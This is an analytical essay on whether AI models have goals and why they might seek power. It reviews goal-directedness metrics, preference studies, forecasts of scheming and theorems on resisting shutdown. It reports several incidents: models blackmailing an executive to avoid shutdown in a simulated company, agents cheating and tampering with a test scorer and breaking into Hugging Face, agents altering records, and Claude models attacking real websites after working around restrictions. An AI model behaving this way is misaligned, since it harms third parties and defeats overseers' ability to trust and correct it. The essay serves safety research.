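In Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that assuming so helps an observer to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They compare two predictions of what a system will do. One gives every available action the same probability. The other assumes that the system is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of competence. The system is goal-directed towards that goal to the extent that the second prediction is better:

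MEG = max E[Σ (log πᵦ(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. *a* is the action the system takes in situation *s*, *n* is the number of actions open to it, and πᵦ is the prediction that assumes a goal. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The maximum is over β, the assumed competence. For a single decision, πᵦ gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the action's expected utility, so all actions are equally likely when β is zero and the best action becomes nearly certain as β grows.

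Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees cheese on one side, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best choice of β predicts exactly this 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

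The score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. It also depends on how easy the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, an agent that pursued the target perfectly scored lower, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

This approach partly answers Shah's objection that every behaviour maximises some utility function. His twitching robot gets a perfect score if the goal can be a particular sequence of twitches, so the researcher has to choose goals about something other than the system's own actions. That is easy for a mouse looking for cheese but hard for a chatbot, whose actions are the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. Their method also requires running other strategies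 in the same environment, and they tried it only in small simulated worlds.

The score also depends on the situations tested. In the training mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, a network that headed for the corner would score equally well for pursuing the cheese and for pursuing the corner. Time horizons raise a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A short test can therefore detect signs of a long-term goal without showing that the goal is long-term.

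### Whether models try their hardest

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a simple ratio:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average score on a task, *R*₀ is the average score from acting at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the score the model would get by fully using its abilities. To estimate *R*ₘₐₓ, the researchers tested each relevant ability separately and then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

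In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five, each 5 to 10 cm high. It could learn their heights only with a measuring tool whose typical error was 10%. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, but averaging nine measurements reduces the error to about 0.3 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages 16 cm, it achieves half the possible gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

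Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They measured a block many times when the task was only to find its height, but every model took fewer measurements when finding the height was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not come close to closing the gap between its abilities and its performance.

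The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property and differs from ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than other models when it also had to work out what to build.

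These results come from a single toy environment and models from early 2025 or before. They also measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that stops measuring early may be following something else it learned in training, such as a tendency to finish quickly, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no other goals.

### Consistent preferences

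One way to look for goals that nobody assigned is to ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best explained the choices:

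P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. The further apart they are, the more often it picks the outcome with the higher average.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' answers were circular for less than 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. The coherence theorems describe this kind of consistency, which developers had not deliberately trained for.

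Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that gave AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

However, the models had to choose A or B and had no neutral option. People who have to call a coin toss may nearly always say heads without caring how it lands. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o, both with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it had to pick one, but when it could answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison.

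This seriously weakens the claim about nationality, but it doesn't settle what GPT-4o would do. Developers train models to give egalitarian answers, so the neutral response may also be learned. Khan and colleagues tested only one model on this point. Some other changes to the questions matter less. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages or rephrased.

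Consistency also depends on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to put prices on what a person would want. A model that thinks someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should also think they would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about their own.

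### Preferences that do not motivate

A catastrophe scenario requires a model that acts on its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, and the researchers had inferred the utilities from similar answers.

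Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a harder test. They first confirmed that seven recent models had consistent preferences. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94% of the choices held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if their entry won. The outcome was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

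| What the prompt added | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high instead of low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A "world-class" role instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models were not already at their limit, because they did better work when the prompt asked for it. Even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better than when there was no prize.

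Harmful prizes did make the work worse, so the consequences of winning can affect a model's behaviour. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which may have caused the drop. The models also may not have believed in the generous sponsor, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models. Still, their experiment is good evidence that a consistent ranking of outcomes can exist without working as a set of goals.

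Other kinds of behaviour follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. This suggests that a model's choices are better evidence of its goals than its stated preferences are.

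### Systematic and random errors

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models go wrong. They ran each model at least 30 times on most tasks and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and close to 1 if its mistakes are nearly all random.

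For coding tasks, each automatic test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose three agents make many attempts at a task with two tests.

| | Pass rate, test 1 | Pass rate, test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Agent C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

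Agents A and B are equally accurate, but A always fails the same test, as it would if it had misunderstood the task, while B fails unpredictably. B's average result on each test is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the correct value of 1, so its squared bias is 0.25. That is half of its error, and the other half is variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

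The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

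The researchers conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but their measurements don't fully support this. One problem is that high incoherence can simply mean that a model's few remaining errors are occasional slips. Agent C, for example, is the best of the three but has the highest incoherence. This problem affects the comparison between small and large models, but not the one between attempts of similar accuracy.

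Varied results can also come from a fixed aim. A burglar who tries a different window every night fails differently each time but always wants the same thing. The models in these experiments also had little reason to pursue a wrong goal, since their training had rewarded correct answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect bias to come to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing.

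Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models rank described outcomes more consistently, while Hägele and colleagues find that larger models are often less consistent in the mistakes they make on hard problems. These two findings about coherence are compatible, just as a doctor can have firm views about which patients to treat first and still make different mistakes from one shift to the next. The real disagreement is about what to expect from future models, and neither kind of test shows how a model behaves when it has both a reason to do something unintended and the means to do it.

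### Blackmail in a simulated company

When an agent does have both, its behaviour can have several explanations. If it has a lasting goal, it should pursue that goal across unrelated tasks, even after any one of them ends. If it is pursuing its assigned task too doggedly, it should stop when the user cancels the task. If it is reward-seeking, its behaviour should depend on what it believes about its grader, as o3's did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. If it is playing a role it learned from its training text, it should behave differently when the story changes.

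Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put models to work in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from company emails that it was about to be shut down and that an executive was having an affair, then threatened to reveal the affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tests, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

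A model might threaten blackmail because it has a lasting wish to survive, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. The emails contained a threat and a secret, much as a thriller would. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later concluded the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The company says its newer models no longer behave this way.

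Role-play is therefore the most likely explanation, though not deliberate pretence. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. A model with a real email account can still do real damage while acting out a story. This behaviour may be easier to train away than a lasting goal. But the blackmail tests are now famous, so good results on them are weaker evidence than they would have been in 2025.

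In a later set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In some cases a model went against the user's instructions because of a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. No user had assigned that aim, and it had no obvious connection with a score, so these cases are better candidates for goals that models bring to a task. Showing that such a motive lasts would take evidence from many unrelated tasks.

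### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

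In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access and resources that the group could share.

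The agents' behavior looks much more like reward-seeking than excessive devotion to the assigned task. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They continued for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating. Much of their effort went into making the answers acceptable to the scorer, which wouldn't help an agent that only wanted to find the answer.

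Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could see how the scorer responded. A simple reward-seeker, which cares only about its own score, would not do this unless it thought that score was already lost. These agents may have been aiming for the group's success, or playing the part of a loyal team member.

The effort also outlasted individual agents, as one passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. But none of the motives in Greenblatt's summary concerns anything beyond the test, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, even though they tried to alter records of what they had done. This is some evidence against a lasting goal, though an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives.

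The attack is hard to reconcile with the prediction that failures on long tasks will mostly be random, because hundreds of agents moved in the same unintended direction for days. But if these models had learned to satisfy scorers, it would fit the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for training that rewards the wrong thing.

Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and only about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in the models people use. Still, the agents' behaviour contrasts strikingly with that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would not measure a block twice.

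The attack also changes the answer to Hadshar's question about power-seeking. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The July attack arguably meets the definition of misaligned power-seeking in Hadshar's review, because the agents gained access to another company's systems and nobody intended them to. However, that access was for a test that would soon be over, and the catastrophe scenarios require agents to have a longer-lasting reason to seek power.

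### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

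Anthropic says that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to end the task. None of them worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. This suggests that the models were doggedly pursuing an assigned task with false information about where they were. But the false information explains only part of their behavior, because when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

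In October 2026, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In most of these cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. That is the persistence Soares expects from any system that can finish long tasks. A model focused on its task may treat a security rule as just another obstacle, which would explain the behavior without a lasting goal. Persistence is a weaker explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5 submitting a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which Fortune reported in its October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. The tip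 served no obvious purpose and may have been the kind of random error that Hägele and colleagues describe.

Working around a website's rules also doesn't show that Claude would resist a user who cancelled the task. In the hacking exercises, some of the models tried to stop without anyone telling them to, which is slightly reassuring.

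## The goals agentic models are expected to have, and why these may lead to power-seeking

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a high score on one test. Catastrophe scenarios concern more capable models that nobody has built yet, so their claims about those models' goals are forecasts.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is one of the fullest forecasts of an agentic model's goals. It is part of the background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, and it considers what goals a fictional model named Agent-3 would have. Agent-3 does the work of human research engineers ten times faster, and 200,000 copies of it do research for the company that made it. The company spends about 95% of its research effort on making the model more capable. A small share of the training tasks involve scoring the model's behaviour against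 a written specification, and software and other AI models do almost all of the scoring.

### Six hypotheses about Agent-3

The simplest possibility is that Agent-3 adopts the written specification. If the specification requires honesty, and graders score the model's answers against it, the model may become honest. The main objection is that graders make mistakes. If a model can score better by seeming honest than by being honest, training will push it away from the specification.

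Agent-3 might instead adopt the goals its developers intended, even where these differ from the written specification. Long documents, like legal codes, have gaps and unintended consequences, and a model this capable could usually tell what the developers meant. But it could understand their intentions without sharing them. The company's hundreds of employees may also want different things, and what they want affects training only indirectly, through the specification and the scores.

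Kokotajlo thinks a distorted version of the specification or the intentions is more likely. A model can finish every task without threatening users, so a rule against threats may survive training. A rule against helping with unethical projects is less likely to, because the model scores lower whenever it refuses a task its graders wanted done. A model may also keep a rule but change its meaning. Suppose the specification tells Agent-3 to serve humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 begins to suspect that humanity would be better off if the company slowed down. Thinking about this takes time away from its tasks, so training favours the convenient conclusion that the company's work is good for everyone. The case against this hypothesis is that a model whose goals had drifted might stop thinking in terms of the specification altogether.

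Another hypothesis is that Agent-3 seeks reinforcement, the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues later tested for in o3. A model with any other aim will sometimes give up points that a reward-seeker would collect, so training should keep moving it towards seeking the score. Kokotajlo suggests this might not happen, because conflicts between the other aim and the score may be too rare to matter in a finite training run, or the aim may match the score so closely that the two never conflict. He also notes that few people, except perhaps drug addicts, are obsessed with whatever reinforces their behaviour. Developers could also expose a reward-seeker by offering it a high score for something the specification plainly forbids.

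A model might also come to value things that accompanied high scores, as the mouse did with the corner of its maze. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 learned to use computers partly by playing thousands of video games, and that it later gets distracted from its work by any counter it can push up. Some of these proxies, such as information, resources and the goodwill of the people in charge, help with nearly every task. At first the model would pursue them because they help with its assignment. But working this out each time takes computation, so training may gradually remove that step and leave a model that pursues them for their own sake. One objection is that following the specification also earns high scores, so it isn't clear why a network would learn a different proxy.

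The last hypothesis covers all other goals. Agent-3 might play the part of an AI from science fiction because it learned from text about such AIs. It might reason its way to an ideology, as some people do, or discover an objective morality if there is one. Or it might have whatever goal is simplest, since a model with almost any goal could do well in training as a way to achieve it. Most conceivable goals fall under this hypothesis, which counts in its favour, but for nearly any one of them, it is hard to explain why training would produce it.

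### Where the forecasters disagree

Kokotajlo and two colleagues, named in the forecast only as Thomas and Eli, each estimated the chance that a given hypothesis would feature prominently in a correct account of Agent-3's goals. Several hypotheses can be right at once, so the estimates add up to more than 100%.

| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
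| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Mixture: goals that switch with context | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Mixture: goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The first six figures in each column add up to about 250%, so each forecaster expected two or three of the six hypotheses to be largely right. Of the six, they disagreed most about reinforcement, giving it 50%, 5% and 20%. The only wider split was over whether Agent-3 would weigh several goals against each other. The 2026 experiments on o3 make 5% look low, but they tested versions without safety training, and Agent-3 would have some.

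No forecaster gave more than a 40% chance that the model's goals would match the specification, or that they would match the developers' intentions. These estimates are low partly because the forecasters imagined a company that is racing its rivals and puts little effort into safety. All three worked on the same scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. In that scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of the specification, and its successor, Agent-4, ends up with proxies and convergent goals.

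*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later forecast, groups goals by how they would survive training. It describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest possible score. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or something closely tied to it, such as being the version of the model that the company deploys. Schemers have some other long-term goal and do well in training to gain influence later. Kludges are patchworks of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Kokotajlo's reinforcement hypothesis describes a fitness-seeker, and many of his proxies would fit into a kludge.

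The essay gives reasons for and against expecting fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges, but does not assign them probabilities. Far more possible goals would make a model a schemer than a fitness-seeker. But a schemer has to work out how a high score serves its real goal, which takes time, and that goal may weaken if training only ever calls for a high score. Kludges work quickly but do badly in situations where they have no ready-made motivation. If the scoring is flawed, the goals that developers intended do not earn the highest score, because an obedient model loses points whenever disobedience would score higher. Those goals could still survive, because training stops well short of the highest possible score and a model's earlier habits strongly influence the result.

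### Goals that switch with context

All three forecasters gave at least 80% to a mixture in which Agent-3 pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that normally maximises profit but would turn to relief work if a disaster struck right outside its offices. The company doesn't think about relief until people are begging for help. If it always weighed relief against profit, it would also donate to distant disasters and prepare for local ones. Agent-3 might similarly pursue high scores 95% of the time and follow the specification only when it plainly forbids something.

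Researchers have already seen simple cases of models whose motivations differ between contexts. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cared about cheating in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Testing such a model in conversation would reveal little about how it behaves when coding.

A model whose goals switch with context might be less dangerous, because it has no reason to prepare for a goal while that goal is inactive. But Kokotajlo points out that an agent with switching goals could often serve all of them better by combining them into one weighted goal. A goal that is active only in some contexts can also be long-term while it is active. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, schemed for the sake of animal welfare in some contexts and to protect its own harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemed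 overall.

### How large and lasting a goal is

Kokotajlo's hypotheses mostly concern what a goal is about. Whether a goal leads to power-seeking depends at least as much on how much the model wants and for how long. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that the usual case for power-seeking applies only to agents that have final goals large-scale enough to benefit from power and that pursue power even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes.

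Some goals clearly fail this condition. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own mind, the milk would arrive later.

Whether seeking power helps an AI reach its goal can depend on how long its task is. Suppose an AI can calculate a million digits of π a day, and its goal is to calculate as many as possible by a deadline. It could first spend 30 days taking over other people's computers and then work ten times as fast. If the deadline is *H* days away, it will have *H* million digits if it keeps calculating, and 10(*H* − 30) million if it takes over the computers first. The takeover produces more digits only if the deadline is more than about 33 days away. An AI whose goal was to calculate only the first million digits would finish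 on the first day and never need more computers.

The risk of failure matters too. If there is an 80% chance that somebody catches the AI and shuts it down before it calculates anything, the takeover yields 2(*H* − 30) million digits on average, which is more than honest work yields only if the deadline is more than 60 days away. If the chance is 90%, the average is (*H* − 30) million digits, which is less than honest work yields however distant the deadline is.

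Short tasks offer less protection if the AI can gain power quickly. If taking over the computers takes 7 hours instead of 30 days, and there is no risk of failure, a takeover is worthwhile whenever the deadline is more than about 8 hours away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had goals limited to one test, but they could break into another company's systems while the test was still running. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work into bounded tasks therefore needs to limit what an AI can do during a task as well as how long the task lasts.

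A reward-seeker's planning horizon is the episode, but Redwood Research points out that a model may define an episode's length in its own way. If it treats its whole deployment as a single episode, taking over may be the best way to get a high score. A related kind of fitness-seeker aims to remain in use, a goal with no natural end, and will give up reward to do so.

Developers cannot train a model on tasks as large as taking over an industry, so a large-scale goal would have to develop from smaller ones. Ngo expects this to happen because goals are made of concepts, and concepts extend to new situations. A model that always earned reward for gathering resources in a simulation might learn the goal of gathering as many as possible, which has no upper limit. Similarly, humans evolved in small communities, yet some now devote their lives to changing the whole world. Developers will also want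 goals to extend like this, because an AI that runs a company has to aim for results years ahead.

The possibility that AI will have large-scale goals is worth taking seriously, but it is not necessarily likely. Ngo thinks superintelligent AI might care less about such goals than people do. He treats agency as a combination of six abilities, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, caring about large-scale effects, internal unity and flexibility. He expects them to develop only if training selects for them. A system trained mainly to answer questions might become extremely intelligent with few of these abilities.

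An AI could also gain power without having a large-scale goal. It could value power for its own sake, as in Kokotajlo's account of resources that become a goal in themselves, or people could hand power over to it. Ngo adds that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many people each extended their influence a little. Many AI agents with modest goals might do the same.

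### Instrumental convergence

The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. He said that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

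The AI that calculates π illustrates most of the list. It cannot calculate anything after someone shuts it down. If someone changed its goal to composing music, it would stop producing digits, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Faster computers and better algorithms would also help it calculate more digits.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both claims are true, an AI will probably want resources that people use, and its intelligence is no reason to expect it to care about people. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe looked like the default outcome of creating superintelligence, though he hedged most steps of the argument.

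### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this idea for a simplified world with a finite number of states. An agent moves from state to state, a reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the moves that bring it the most reward.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose an AI can choose Stop, which shuts it down, or Continue, which lets it choose one of three outcomes, B, C or D. Its goal depends only on the final outcome. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to shutdown, B, C and D in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18, so Continue is the better choice in three-quarters of these assignments.

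This fraction is the same for any four different starting values. If Continue led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be better 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the possible futures after Continue include a relabelled copy of all the possible futures after Stop, and the agent can reach each set of futures only by making the corresponding choice. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make Continue optimal as make Stop optimal. When they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean most rearrangements in this sense.

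They also define the power of a state *s* as a number:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that whatever it does. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

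Power in this sense is how well an agent can expect to do before its goal is known. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move freely between two states, each has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three such states, it is 3/4.

Being shut down is usually like entering a state that the agent cannot leave. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues infer that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to seize resources at the expense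 of others.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly in a finite world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to learned behaviour. But as Turner argued in the essay on reward that year, a trained model won't necessarily try to maximise the reward function its developers used, so what most reward functions favour may not predict what the model will do.

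The result also depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an AI counts sheep forever. If Stop leads to a Dreamland with 1,000 states while Continue still leads to three outcomes, then by the same counting Stop is better 1,000 times in 1,003. Developers could apparently make almost any AI choose Stop by adding enough states to Dreamland.

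This is unreliable, because a sensible agent would value different flocks of sheep about equally. But if similar outcomes have similar values, we can't infer much from the number of outcomes, and that applies to Continue too. One could defend the argument by assuming that the futures open to an active AI differ in ways that matter for most goals, while the states of Dreamland do not. That is plausible, but the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the AI's goals.

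Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over. The theorem helps to explain why an AI that was already doing something harmful would be hard to stop, but not why it would do something harmful in the first place. An agent with a harmless goal, such as saving whales, would also prefer to keep its options open.

### Random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by assuming that an AI's desires are random. If the AI has two possible plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one plan involves taking over the world. With more plans, Gallow finds that the AI is more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to further choices.

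An AI's bias towards keeping its desires works much like the choice between Stop and Continue. Suppose an AI that keeps its desires can choose between a car and a boat, while an AI that changes them will certainly choose the car. The three possible results are a car with new desires, a car with the old ones, and a boat with the old ones. If the value of each result is drawn at random from the same range, one of the two results with the old desires is best two times in three. Keeping its desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports, and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

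The bias towards further choices can lead an AI to risk its own survival, even though it resembles a preference for survival. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so random desires are more likely to favour pulling the trigger. Removing humanity might also leave an AI with fewer choices, since other agents keep creating new decisions, but it would remove everyone who could shut the AI down, so the overall effect is unclear. The biases can also conflict. In a reply to a commenter, Gallow said that plans with many later choices tend to be less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other.

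He concludes that these biases at most weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. An AI that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had not survived. Survival therefore adds options and removes almost none, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than not. The same is true of free information, because the agent can ignore it.

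Most real choices close off some options and open others, so it may be impossible to say which choice gives an AI more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI can choose either Shield or Boost. Shield lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An AI that is happy with every outcome except one prefers Shield, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, while Boost gives it only a 5/6 chance. An AI that wants one particular outcome prefers Boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So predicting the choice requires knowing something about the AI's goals.

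However, both of these AIs would want the power to bring about any outcome they chose. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance at nearly absolute power than about one among many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. He also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. This answers Gallow's point about unlikely actions only if the chance is that high, which Tarsney does not claim to have shown.

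### Goals that come from training

Developers don't pick a model's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

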